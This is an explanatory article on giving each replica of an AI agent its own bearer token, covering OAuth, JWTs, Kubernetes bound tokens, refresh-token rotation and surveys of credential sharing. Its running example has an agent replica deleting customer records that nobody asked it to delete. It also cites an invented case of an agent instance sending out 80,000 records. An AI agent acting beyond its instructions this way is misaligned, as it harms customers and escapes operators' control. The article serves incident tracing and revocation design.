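# Separate bearer tokens for each replica of an AI agent: authentication, attribution and revocation

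## What are bearer tokens, replicas and ordinals?

A bearer token is a string of characters that serves as a credential for whoever presents it. AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose actions and then carry them out through other services, such as databases and mail systems. Companies give agents bearer tokens so that they can access these services. Many companies also run several copies of the same agent, called replicas, at once to keep up with the work. If all the replicas present the same token, the services cannot tell them apart. The alternative is to give each replica its own token.

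Suppose a company runs a support agent that reads customers' messages and can look up, correct and delete their records. The agent runs as five replicas, agent-0 to agent-4. One replica deletes several hundred records, although no customer asked for this. The staff want to find out which replica did it and stop that replica while the other four keep answering customers.

Suppose the five replicas share a token. When the records service receives a deletion request, it first checks that the token is genuine to establish who is calling, which is authentication. It then checks whether this caller may delete records, which is authorization. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), describes authorization as the question of whether a given agent may take a given action for a given party at a given moment.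 Both checks succeed, because the token is genuine and the company intended its support agent to be able to delete records.

Afterwards the staff open the service's log and find the deletions under a token that all five replicas hold. This prevents attribution, which means establishing from the records which replica acted and for whom. The staff can still use revocation, which makes a credential stop working before it would expire, but revoking this token stops all five replicas. If each replica had held its own token, the staff could have traced the deletions to the token issued to agent-2, for example, and revoked only that one. Separate tokens alone would not have prevented the deletions. They help people find and stop a replica after it has acted, but they prevent an action only if the company also gives the replicas different permissions.

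### A credential that works for any holder

The OAuth 2.0 standard RFC 6750 (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Similarly, anyone who holds a cloakroom ticket can use it to collect the coat.

A replica sends the token with every request, usually in a line called the Authorization header. The request that deleted one of the records might have looked like this, with Jones and Hardt's own sample string as the token:

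```
DELETE /customers/4417 HTTP/1.1
Host: records.example.com
Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM
```

The first line gives the action and the record, the second gives the address of the service, and the third gives the token. If agent-2 and agent-3 sent the same request, only the token could distinguish the two. Jones and Hardt also describe how to put the token in the web address, but advise against it because servers tend to log web addresses, and an attacker may find the token in the logs.

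If the token has expired or been revoked, the service should return the status code 401 and the error `invalid_token`. If the token is valid but does not cover the requested action, the service should return 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`. The standard allows a caller that receives `invalid_token` to request a new token and try again, so revoking agent-2's current token is not enough to stop it permanently.

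Like a bearer token, a password works for anyone who learns it, but it usually gives access to everything an account can do until the owner changes it. An access token, the kind of token that OAuth systems issue, has a limited scope and lifetime. For example, agent-2's might allow it to read and delete customer records for the next hour and nothing else. Jones and Hardt recommend a lifetime of an hour or less. The main OAuth standard, RFC 6749, was developed partly because of problems with passwords. Hardt (2012) explains in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that people used to give their passwords to outside applications, and an owner who wanted to shut out one application had to change the password, which shut out all the others too. Similarly, if five replicas share one token, a company can't revoke it for one replica without shutting out the other four.

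The holder of a signing key never sends the key itself, but uses it to compute a signature over a message, which the recipient checks against a matching public key. Someone who intercepts the message gets one signature and cannot produce more. With a bearer token, the client sends the whole token in every request, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. Jones and Hardt therefore require encrypted connections. Some systems also issue sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a caller who proves possession of a particular private key.

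### Who issues the token and who checks it

OAuth is a framework for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it the owner's password. Hardt distinguishes four roles:

- The client is the program that makes the requests, here the support agent. The word does not refer to the company's customers.
- The resource server receives the token and decides whether to carry out the request. The records service has this role.
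- The authorization server checks the client's credentials and issues access tokens. Many companies already run such a system for their employees' logins.
- The resource owner is whoever can grant access to the data, which may be a customer, an employee or the company itself.

Agent-2 presents a credential to the authorization server, which checks it and returns an access token and the token's lifetime in seconds (3,600 in Jones and Hardt's example). Agent-2 then attaches the token to each request, and the records service validates the token before acting. If the agent works on behalf of a person, the authorization server first needs that person's approval. If it works on behalf of the company, Hardt's standard lets the client's own credentials serve as the approval.

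South treats an agent that calls outside services as an ordinary OAuth client, and finds that the existing OAuth framework works well within one organisation when a user is present. The framework may be inadequate when agents cross organisational boundaries, run unattended for long periods or act for several people at once.

### Opaque tokens and signed tokens

How the records service validates a token depends on how the authorization server built it. An opaque token, such as the sample in the request above, is a string with no readable content, so the service has to look up what it stands for, often by querying the authorization server. Alternatively, the authorization server can put the information in the token and sign it, which lets the service check the token without contacting the authorization server.

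The usual format for the second design is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, specify. A signed JWT has three parts with full stops between them: a header that names the signature algorithm, a set of statements called claims, and the signature. The claims travel in an encoding that makes them safe to put in a web address. Encoding is not encryption, so anyone who gets hold of an ordinary signed token can read it, but any change to the claims makes the signature invalid. Decoded, the claims in a token for one of the five replicas might be these:

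```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example.com/",
  "sub": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://records.example.com/",
  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "iat": 1796137200,
  "exp": 1796140800,
  "jti": "7c1e0492"
}
```

The `iss` (issuer) claim identifies the authorization server that issued the token. The `sub` (subject) claim identifies the party the claims are about. The `aud` (audience) claim identifies the service the token is for, and any other service must reject the token. The `exp` claim gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 16:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, an hour after the time of issue in `iat`. The `jti` claim is an identifier that no other token should have.

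Jones and colleagues leave all of these claims optional. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, makes them compulsory for access tokens in this format, along with `client_id`, the identifier of the application. Under Bertocci's profile, the resource server verifies the signature with the authorization server's key, compares the issuer and audience with the expected values, and checks that the token has not expired, allowing a few minutes for differences between clocks. The resource server does not need to consult the authorization server about each token, but if it makes only these checks, it will keep accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

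The signature shows who issued the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not who is presenting it. A signed JWT sent as shown above is therefore still a bearer token, and agent-3 could use agent-2's copy without the records service detecting any difference.

Under Bertocci's rule, `sub` should identify the user who approved the access or, if no user was involved, the client application. It does not identify the replica in either case. Five replicas can therefore hold five different tokens that share the same `sub` and `client_id` and differ only in their `jti` and timestamps. To trace a `jti` in the log back to agent-2, the staff need either a record of which replica received which token or a replica name that the authorization server wrote into the token.

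### Replicas, ordinals and instances

A replica is one of several copies of the same service running at the same time. How a replica gets its name depends on the system that runs it. One common system is Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs on a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes starts programs in units called Pods, each made up of one or more containers (a container is a program packaged with what it needs to run). In the example, each replica of the support agent is one Pod.

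Two Kubernetes arrangements matter here. The first is the Deployment, which Kubernetes' *Workloads* recommends for services that keep no data of their own between requests. The Pods in a Deployment are interchangeable, and Kubernetes can replace any of them at any time. If a support agent runs as a Deployment with five replicas, none of the replicas has a fixed place.

The second arrangement, which Kubernetes' *StatefulSets* describes, also starts all its Pods from one specification, but gives each a persistent number called an ordinal. By default, the ordinals for N replicas run from 0 to N − 1. Kubernetes names each Pod after the set and its ordinal, so a StatefulSet called "agent" with five replicas consists of agent-0 to agent-4. The ordinal belongs to a place in the set. If the company reduces the set from five replicas to three, Kubernetes removes agent-4 and then agent-3, and the others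 keep their names.

Kubernetes also adds the ordinal to each Pod as a label, which staff can use to filter their own logs. The agent's requests do not include this label, so a records service outside the cluster can log the ordinal only if the request or the token contains it. Not everyone wants a StatefulSet, which is meant for applications that need persistent storage, a stable network address or an ordered start and stop. By default, Kubernetes will not start agent-3 until agent-2 is ready.

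An instance is one running process or session, meaning one continuous run of the agent from start to stop, whoever is using it. If the machine running agent-2 fails, Kubernetes can create a new Pod with the same name and ordinal, but that Pod is a new instance. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* explains that the two Pods have different UIDs, the unique identifiers that Kubernetes assigns at creation. According to Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs*, a UID is unique across the whole cluster, but a Pod's name is unique only within its namespace, a named division of the cluster. A company could therefore run one agent-2 for testing and another for live customers in separate namespaces.

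A Pod's UID does not always identify a single process, because Kubernetes can restart a crashed container inside the same Pod without changing the UID. A company that wants to identify a single process has to record something else as well, such as when the process started.

### The registered application and its running instances

OAuth identifies the caller by a client identifier, the `client_id` in the token above, which usually refers to something larger than a replica. A client receives this identifier when it registers with the authorization server, before making its first request. Hardt specifies that the identifier is not a secret and cannot be used alone to authenticate anyone. In the example, the company registers the support agent once, and all five replicas run under that registration.

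*OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (Richer, Jones and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes client software from a client instance, which is a deployed copy of that software. It allows each instance to have its own client identifier or all instances to share one.

McGuinness's *OAuth registers clients. Agent platforms run instances* applies the distinction to agents. A registration usually lasts for years. An instance may be a container that started 90 seconds ago, or a sub-agent that another agent launched for part of a task. Neither a single request nor a customer organisation counts as an instance, because a request happens within an instance and one instance can serve many organisations.

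To support a proposed addition to OAuth, McGuinness imagines an incident much like the company's. An instance of a vendor's "planner-agent" sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address, using a valid token and permissions that a user named Alice had approved. The log records the application, the user and the permission. But the vendor runs thousands of instances, and the investigators cannot tell which one made the call or whether another instance had launched it. Because the case is invented, it is not evidence of how often such things happen. The difficulty follows from the design, since an identifier shared by every instance cannot distinguish between them.

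With a conventional program, the application's name may be enough to start repairs, because copies that follow the same fixed instructions tend to have the same faults. Replicas of an AI agent run the same code but can behave differently, because each works from its own inputs and memory. For example, agent-2 may have read a message that the other four never received. Even two replicas with identical inputs and memory may act differently, because the language model chooses its output partly by random sampling.

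## What goes wrong when replicas share one credential, and how common is sharing?

Giving every replica the same credential takes the least work. The company puts one key in the configuration that all the replicas start from, so a new replica can call the records service as soon as it runs. This works well until one replica misbehaves or the staff have to replace the key.

### Logs that show only the service

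For each request, the records service can log the time, the action, the record, the network address and whatever identity the token carries. If the five replicas share a token, the identity is always the same. The network address often is too, because replicas in one cluster commonly reach outside services through a single address. When both are the same, the staff can only compare times, by searching the replicas' own logs for a deletion at the same moment. This may work if only one replica was busy, but it fails if several were deleting records in the same second or if the faulty replica logged nothing.

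Sharing a token can also make the fault harder to notice. Suppose five replicas each normally delete ten records an hour, and agent-2 starts deleting 40. If agent-2 had its own token, an operator could see that its deletions had quadrupled. With a shared token, the operator sees only the total rise from 50 to 80, which could pass for a busy hour.

In the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), a group of identity specialists told NIST, the US standards agency, that anomaly detection, rate limits and audit logs all assume that each credential belongs to one actor who behaves fairly consistently. The group was mainly concerned with people who lend their own passwords, keys and session cookies to agents, a practice it called the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Its members reported that private equity firms had AI assistants reading documents and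 email under the partners' logins, and that insurers' agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then attribute the agent's work to the person. The group did not say how many firms do this.

An investigator cannot tell whether a person or a program made the decision when an agent uses a borrowed login, as in the insurers' case. When replicas share a token, as in the support agent's case, the investigator knows that the company's software deleted the records but not which copy did it. The OpenID Foundation group's main recommendation, that agents should have their own identities, solves the insurers' problem, but it solves the support agent's only if each copy gets a separate identity.

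### One revocation stops every replica

This matters more as the number of replicas grows. Suppose a company runs 50 replicas, and each has a 1% chance of leaking its credential in a given month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. Sharing a credential doesn't change this figure, because there are still 50 places where a leak can happen.

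If the replicas share a credential, the staff have to revoke it for all 50 after any leak, so the expected number of replicas stopped in a month is 50 × 0.395, or about 20. If each replica has its own token, the staff revoke only the tokens that leaked, and the expected number is 50 × 0.01, or 0.5.

In general, for n replicas and a probability p of a leak from each, the expected number stopped is n(1 − (1 − p)^n) with a shared credential and np with separate ones. With p at 1%, this gives:

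| Replicas | Chance of at least one leak | Expected number stopped, shared credential | Expected number stopped, separate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 20 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 497 | 5 |

For the five-replica support agent, the advantage is small. The calculation assumes that the staff revoke a shared credential at most once a month. If they revoke it after every leak, the expected number of stoppages for 50 replicas rises from 20 to 25, because some months have more than one leak.

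The assumption that tokens leak independently is more doubtful. Replicas start from the same software and often fetch their tokens from the same store. If an attacker breaks into that store, all 50 tokens leak together, and the staff have to cut off all 50 replicas, just as they would if the replicas shared one token. To revoke only one token, the staff also need to know which one leaked. If they find out only that "a support agent's token" is for sale, they will probably revoke every one.

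Separate tokens don't limit what a thief can read. If each of the 50 tokens gives access to every customer record, a thief with agent-2's token can read them all, just as with a shared token. To reduce the data at risk, the company has to narrow each replica's permissions, for example by letting it read only the records of the customers it serves.

### One replica can use up the shared rate limit

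Many services limit how many requests a caller may make in a given time. If a service counts requests by token, replicas that share a token also share one allowance.

Suppose the records service accepts up to 1,000 requests a minute from each token. The five replicas share one token and normally send 100 requests each, or 500 in total. Then agent-2 gets stuck in a loop and sends 5,000 a minute. The service now receives 5,400 requests a minute and accepts 1,000. If it accepts them in order of arrival, and the replicas' requests are evenly mixed, only about 74 of the 400 requests from the four healthy replicas get through each minute. Those replicas will probably retry their failed requests, which adds to the traffic. If each replica had its own token and an allowance of 200, agent-2 would exhaust only its own allowance and the others would continue normally.

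Such loops are a particular risk with agents, which typically plan a step, carry it out, look at the result and plan again. The OpenID Foundation group warned that an attacker can supply input that keeps an agent calling tools until it has spent its owner's credits. An agent can also loop without an attacker, for instance by retrying a step that keeps failing.

Separate tokens give each replica its own allowance only if the service counts usage by token. Some services count by customer account instead, so five tokens from one account still share one allowance. The company then has to impose its own limit on each replica before requests leave its network. It can do this in a gateway, a proxy that all the agents' outside calls pass through, but the gateway must be able to tell the replicas apart.

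### Every replica needs the new key at once

Companies replace keys on a schedule, and urgently after a leak. If staff cancel a shared key before every replica has the new one, the replicas still using the old key fail. Staff can avoid this by leaving both keys valid for a while, but a thief who holds the old key can then keep using it. The changeover takes longer when programs read their key only at startup, because staff have to restart every replica.

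Changing a key takes longest when a developer has written it into the program itself, because the company then has to change and redeploy the program. Developers often do this with agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Itamar Apelblat, the chief executive of Token Security, says it is often the quickest way to get a demonstration working. His company's research found that 51% of the actions agentic chatbots take on outside services rely on hard-coded credentials. Token Security sells products for managing agents' identities, so it benefits from a high number. But Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) describes a survey for another vendor, the password manager company 1Password, in which about a quarter of developers put credentials directly into scripts or configuration files.

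If each replica has its own token, staff can replace agent-0's, check that agent-0 still works, and then move on to agent-1, so a mistake affects only one replica. But 50 replicas then need 50 replacement tokens, which is too many to handle by hand if tokens are short-lived. The OpenID Foundation group wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes, and criticised companies that store tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents. A replica whose token expires within minutes has to renew it automatically, and renewal can fail if replicas share a credential.

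### Two replicas with the same refresh token

Many OAuth systems give a client a refresh token along with its first access token. The refresh token lasts longer, and the client sends it only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token. Someone who steals a refresh token can keep obtaining access tokens, so many authorization servers accept each refresh token only once. Under this practice, called refresh-token rotation, every renewal returns a new refresh token and cancels the previous one.

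The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, explains in RFC 9700, its security guide for OAuth, how rotation exposes a theft. If a thief and the rightful client both hold the same refresh token, one of them will eventually present it after the other has used it. Two honest replicas that share a refresh token produce the same pattern:

1. Agent-2 and agent-3 both hold the refresh token R0, and their access tokens are about to expire.
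2. Agent-2 sends R0 to the authorization server and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R1. The server cancels R0 but keeps a record that R1 replaced it.
3. Agent-3 still has R0 in its memory and sends it.
4. The server finds that R0 is no longer valid. Agent-3 might be a thief with a copy of R0, or it might be the rightful client, in which case a thief obtained R1. The server cannot tell which, so it revokes R1 as well.

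Neither replica can now renew its access. Agent-2 can keep working until its latest access token expires, unless the server revokes that too. Someone then has to authorise the agent again, often by logging in through a browser, so an agent running overnight may wait hours. Copying a snapshot of a running machine can cause the same failure, even if every replica started with its own refresh token.

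If each replica keeps a private copy of R0, the second renewal fails whether it comes a second or an hour after the first. Developers often call this failure a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two programs acts first, although timing hardly matters in this case.

Not every agent is exposed to this. RFC 9700 requires either rotation or sender-constrained refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs that cannot keep their credentials secret, such as an application on a user's laptop. A support agent on the company's own servers can keep its credentials secret. If it acts only for the company, it usually has no refresh token, because Hardt's standard advises against issuing one in that case. Agents that run under a person's login, as coding agents often do, are most at risk.

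Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stores a user's login in a file called `auth.json`. Several Codex processes on one machine can read the same file, and users running several at once saw repeated errors about failed renewals. Celia Chen's *Fix: proactive auth refresh to reload guarded disk state first* (2026) traced the errors to processes that kept an old copy of the login in memory. One process would renew the login and write the new refresh token to the file. Another would then find its own copy out of date and send the old refresh token without checking the file.

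To reproduce the fault, Chen started two processes with the same login file and pointed them at a mock authorization server that recorded their requests. Before the fix, the server received two requests with the same refresh token, and process B kept using the old one. After the fix, process B read the file before sending a request and found the new token there, so the server received only one request. The test confirms the first three steps above but not the fourth, because Chen's results do not show the server cancelling process A's new token.

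Codex users did run into servers that refused a used token. An earlier repair, *Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, responded to continuing reports of a message that a user's refresh token "was already used" and that they needed to sign in again. The developer described one scenario in which a user starts two copies of Codex and then logs in to a different account. The first copy renews the old account's login but does not save the replacement token, because the file where it would be saved now belongs to the new account. When the second copy resumes, its refresh token no longer works and it cannot find the replacement.

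Users of other coding agents have reported similar trouble. *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session during parallel agent spawns*, a report on Anthropic's Claude Code, says that a session that launched three or four agents in parallel sometimes lost its own login partway through the work. The suggested workaround was to run at most three agents and start them 30 seconds apart. In *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that with about four windows open, at least one required a new login within a day. The user attributed this to windows not sharing updated tokens, though one user's diagnosis is weaker evidence than Chen's test. These reports show that the fault happens in widely used products, but none gives a rate.

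Some authorization servers accept a refresh token that has already been used. Ping Identity, which sells login systems, lets customers set a grace period during which an old refresh token still works. Auth0, another seller, describes a stricter response, in which the server invalidates the whole family of refresh tokens descended from the original when someone presents a used one. A grace period spares legitimate replicas an unnecessary logout, but it also gives a thief more time to use a stolen token.

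The online shopping platform Shopify had a one-hour retry window for refresh tokens. In *Is the 1-hour refresh-token retry window a stable contract*, a developer noted that any app with several workers can accidentally send the same refresh token twice. Under strict rotation, the developer's app would then have to wait for a merchant to open it again, which might never happen. Shopify has since changed the rule. *More resilient refresh-token recovery for expiring offline tokens* explains that an old refresh token now stays usable until the app begins using its replacement. This works well for an app that lost the server's reply, but less well for replicas, because agent-2 may start using its new token immediately while agent-3 still holds only the old one.

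Replicas can also share a login but coordinate renewals, as Codex now does by reading the file before renewing. This is easier on one machine than across many. For automated jobs that run Codex under a user's account, OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* instead tells users to keep one `auth.json` per machine or per series of sequential jobs, and never to share it among concurrent jobs.

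OpenAI recommends API keys for most automated jobs. An API key does not change with use, so it cannot fail in this way. The OpenID Foundation group would rather eliminate API keys, since a stolen one keeps working until somebody notices. Both positions are reasonable, but they address different risks. A shared API key removes the refresh-token problem but not the other four. A separate login for each replica addresses all five, if the company can manage that many logins.

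### What happened in actual incidents

The theft of tokens from Salesloft in August 2025 is probably the best-known case of this kind. Salesloft's Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams, used OAuth tokens to access its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. Attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies. Salesloft and Salesforce then revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens, which also cut off customers whose data the attackers had not taken.

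Each Drift customer had authorised its own connection, so customers did not share one token. This did not contain the theft, because the attackers could take many tokens together. Giving each replica of Drift its own token as well would have helped little if Salesloft had stored them all in the same place. Sender-constrained tokens would have helped more, provided the attackers had not also obtained the matching private keys.

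A smaller incident from 2026 appears in the 1Password survey, where a senior network administrator at an unnamed mid-sized company described a major outage in the previous quarter. An AI agent had kept using an expired credential, and nobody knew until systems failed. The administrator told the survey that tracing the fault "took forever" because the company kept almost no audit trail for non-human accounts, Help Net Security reports. It is unclear whether the agent shared its credential with anything else. If the agent had run as several replicas whose tokens expired at different times, perhaps only one replica would have failed. But separate tokens would not have shortened the search at a company that hardly logged their use.

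Separate identities also don't prevent an agent from doing harm within its permissions. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* reports that in March 2026 an AI agent at Meta passed every identity check and still exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have had it. With a token for each replica, Meta could at most have identified and stopped the responsible copy more quickly.

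### How common is sharing?

Several surveys in 2026 asked companies about their agents' credentials, but none asked about replicas. Most of the surveys had a sponsor that sells products for managing these credentials.

The most detailed figures come from VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, a survey from June 2026 of 107 organisations with more than 100 employees. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked how they manage the identity of their agents, and whether each agent has its own credentials or agents share them. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

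- 32% said that every agent has its own managed identity with limited permissions.
- 48% said that some agents have such identities but many still share credentials.
- 32% said that agents mostly run on shared API keys, or on credentials borrowed from people or service accounts (accounts that belong to software).

Some form of sharing was reported by 74 of the 107 organisations (69%). About 34 said that every agent has its own identity, but VentureBeat counts only 22 as free of sharing, so about a dozen must have chosen contradictory answers, perhaps because they were thinking of different groups of agents.

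VentureBeat also found that 63.5% of the organisations with credential sharing had experienced an incident or a near miss in the past year, against 40.9% of the 22 without it. It calls this an association, not proof of causation, but suggests that the gap is significant. Because the second group is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 46 percentage points. Companies that run more agents may also be more likely both to share credentials and to have incidents.

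The respondents volunteered, and most came from mid-sized companies, so 69% is at best a rough guide to companies in general. VentureBeat also has a commercial interest in the subject because it publishes paid articles for security companies. Cisco sponsored one, *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), which promotes better identity systems for agents. In a separate VentureBeat survey, summarized in *Agentic security*, credential sharing affected nearly two-thirds of agent fleets.

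Discussions of shared credentials often cite a second survey, for which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, collected 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. That figure does not measure how many could tell one replica from another, since a company that always distinguishes agents from people could still be unable to tell agent-2 from agent-3.

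The survey also asked organisations which identities their agents use. Shared service accounts were named by 43%, human users' identities by 31%, and workload identities, which a system gives to running software based on evidence about where and how it runs, by 52%. The answers add up to more than 100%, so many organisations use several. Some of the 52% may also be sharing an identity, because all the replicas of a service can have the same workload identity. Disabling an identity or revoking a token was the most common way to contain an agent, at 49%. For an agent on a shared account, this would also stop everything else that uses the account.

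Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

Gravitee (2026), a company that sells software for managing agents, commissioned a larger survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. It announced that 47% of agents at large US and British firms have no active monitoring or security, and that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an agent-related incident in the past year. The second figure combines confirmed and suspected incidents, so it is weak evidence of how many firms suffered harm. The announcement gives no figure for credential sharing, so it is not evidence that sharing is common.

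By contrast, in a study by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates and Cequence Security, another vendor, only 3% of organisations acknowledged that their agents share or inherit credentials. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 54.5% required a unique identity for each agent and enforced the rule, and another 32.2% had the rule but did not enforce it consistently. The study surveyed 202 IT and security leaders, according to TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*.

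The gap between 3% and 69% probably reflects differences in the questions more than differences between the companies. The Cequence figure is based on company policy and excludes companies with an unenforced rule. VentureBeat asked about practice and counted a company if any of its agents shared credentials. If the 32.2% with an unenforced rule also have some sharing, the Cequence figure rises to about 35%, still only about half of VentureBeat's.

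None of these numbers measures the share of companies whose replicas use one credential. A company with separate identities for its support, billing and coding agents would truthfully tell VentureBeat that every agent has its own, even if 50 replicas of the support agent all used the same token. And a company whose agents share a key may run only one copy of each. To measure sharing among replicas, researchers would have to ask companies how many running copies use each credential.

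## How does each replica get its own token?

A new replica has to prove who it is before it can receive a token, but it doesn't yet have a credential to prove it with. Engineers call this the first-credential problem, or "secret zero". The authorization server can't just trust a replica that says it is agent-2, because agent-3 or an attacker's program could say the same. If the company put a password in the configuration that all five replicas start from, it would keep outsiders away, but any replica could use the password to ask for agent-2's token.

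A person or system that the issuer already trusts therefore has to vouch for the replica. There are four methods to choose from, and they differ mainly in who vouches. A deployment tool can give each replica a random token, Kubernetes can issue a token for each Pod, a system called SPIRE can inspect a running program and issue it an identity, or a launcher can derive each replica's token from one token for the whole fleet.

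### A random token for each replica, checked at a gateway

The simplest method is to generate a random string for each replica and record which replica has which string. A gateway can keep this record so that outside services don't need it. mostlydev's *cllama*, an open-source gateway for language model requests, works this way. It is part of Clawdapus, a project for running groups of agents in containers. In April 2026, ecosyste.ms' *cllama* (2026) listed the code with one star and no forks, so *cllama* illustrates the method but isn't evidence that companies commonly use it.

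A cllama token consists of the agent's identifier, a colon and 48 hexadecimal characters. Agent-2's might look like this:

```
agent-2:9f3c41d07be2586a1c94e0d7f3b82a65c7190e4bd8f2a36e
```

Each hexadecimal character represents four bits, so the secret part has 192 random bits and about 6 × 10^57 possible values. An attacker who tried a trillion values a second would need about 10^38 years on average to find the right one.

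A request from agent-2 goes through these steps:

1. Before the replicas start, an operator runs the command `claw up`. It generates a token for each agent, puts the token in that agent's container and writes a copy to a file that the gateway can read. The model provider's real API key goes only to the gateway.
2. Agent-2 sends its request to the gateway, with its token in the Authorization header.
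3. The gateway reads the identifier before the colon, opens agent-2's file and compares the token there with the one in the request.
4. If they match, the gateway removes agent-2's token, adds the real API key and forwards the request to the provider.
5. The gateway passes the response back and logs agent-2's identifier with the time, the model and the cost.

The project calls this "credential starvation", because an agent that never holds the real key has to go through the gateway. The provider still receives the same key for every replica, so the company can tell replicas apart only by using the gateway's log. To trace deletions in the records service, the company has to route requests to that service through a gateway too. Later versions of cllama can do this by carrying out an agent's tool calls themselves.

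Neither the token nor the gateway's file in the project's example has an expiry time, so the token works until an operator replaces it. A company that wants these tokens to expire has to add a time limit to the file and needs a way to deliver new tokens to replicas that are already running.

Clawdapus can also run several copies of one service. mostlydev's *pod* (2026), which documents the code that reads the deployment file, lists a `Count` field for each service and a map from each "expanded service name" to a token. This suggests that each copy gets its own token. An older version of mostlydev's *Clawdapus* shows copies named crypto-crusher-0, crypto-crusher-1 and crypto-crusher-2, but only in an example of a planned feature. A service called "agent" with a count of five would probably get five tokens, one each for agent-0 to agent-4.

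With this method, the operator who runs the deployment command vouches for the replicas. mostlydev's *Clawdapus* doesn't allow registration at runtime, so `claw up` assigns every identity before the replicas start. Agent-2 doesn't have to prove who it is to get a token, because the token is already in its container when it starts. Anyone who can read the files that `claw up` writes can impersonate any replica. To add a sixth replica, someone has to run the command again, which is easy for a small fleet but awkward for one that grows and shrinks automatically with demand.

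### How a gateway should store and compare tokens

The file that cllama reads contains the whole token in plain text, so anyone who copies the gateway's directory has every replica's token. Storing only a hash of each token is safer. A hash is a fixed-length value that is easy to compute from the token but practically impossible to reverse. When a request arrives, the gateway hashes its token and compares the result with the stored hash.

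A fast hash function such as SHA-256 is enough for these tokens, because nobody can guess 192 random bits. Passwords need deliberately slow hash functions because people choose passwords that an attacker can guess. Hashing can't protect the provider's real API key, though. The gateway has to send that key with every request, so it must keep the key in a usable form, and an attacker who breaks into the gateway can take it.

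The time a comparison takes can also leak information about the secret. An ordinary comparison of two strings stops at the first character that differs, so a guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure this difference can find the secret one character at a time. With 16 possible values for each of 48 characters, that takes at most 768 guesses, although the attacker would have to repeat each one many times to average out network delays. Like cllama, the gateway should therefore use a constant-time comparison, which takes equally long wherever the strings differ.

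The identifier before the colon is unverified until the secret comparison succeeds. If a gateway logged requests under "agent-2" before checking the secret, anyone could fill agent-2's log with failed requests that look like its own. A gateway that uses the identifier to find a file, as cllama does, should also accept only identifiers it has on record. Otherwise an attacker could send something like `../` as the identifier and make the gateway open a file in another directory.

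### Kubernetes tokens bound to one Pod

Kubernetes can issue and renew tokens without an operator handling them. Every Pod runs under a service account, and the five replicas of the support agent would normally share one. Each replica can still have its own token, because Kubernetes can bind a token to a single Pod. According to Google Cloud, bound tokens became the default in Kubernetes 1.21. Each one is valid for a limited time and a particular audience, and is tied to a particular object, such as a Pod.

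The company asks for such a token in the specification that all five replicas start from:

```
volumes:
  - name: records-token
    projected:
      sources:
        - serviceAccountToken:
            audience: https://records.example.com/
            expirationSeconds: 3600
            path: token
```

This defines a projected volume, a directory that Kubernetes fills with files for the Pod. The specification contains no secret, so the replicas can share it safely. Each then receives a different token:

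1. Kubernetes assigns agent-2's Pod to a machine. A program called the kubelet runs on every machine in the cluster and starts the Pods there.
2. The kubelet uses its own credential to request a token for agent-2 from the API server, the cluster's central control program. The design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, allows a kubelet to do this for Pods on its own machine and requires it to ask for tokens bound to a Pod.
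3. The API server signs a JWT that includes the Pod's name and UID.
4. The kubelet writes the JWT to a file in the projected volume. Agent-2 reads the file and sends the token with its requests.
5. The kubelet replaces the token once it has passed 80% of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old, as Red Hat's *Configuring bound service account tokens using volume projection* explains. A one-hour token is therefore due for replacement after 48 minutes.

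The agent's own code has to load the new token. If agent-2 reads the file only at startup, it will work for an hour and then fail. According to *Kubernetes service account tokens*, a program that re-reads the file for every request always has a fresh token.

If someone deletes agent-2's Pod, the API server stops accepting that Pod's token. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that the server checks the name and UID in each bound token it receives. A replacement Pod for agent-2 has a new UID, so the old Pod's token doesn't work for it either. The same page describes tokens bound to a Secret, a Kubernetes object for confidential data. An operator can revoke such a token by deleting the Secret while the Pod keeps running.

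As with any signed token, the records service won't detect either deletion before the token expires unless it checks with the issuer. Here the issuer is the API server, so the company has to let the service connect to its cluster for this check.

The records service also has to trust the cluster as a token issuer. If it accepts only tokens from the company's authorization server, agent-2 can present its Kubernetes token to that server as proof of identity and receive an access token, provided the server supports this.

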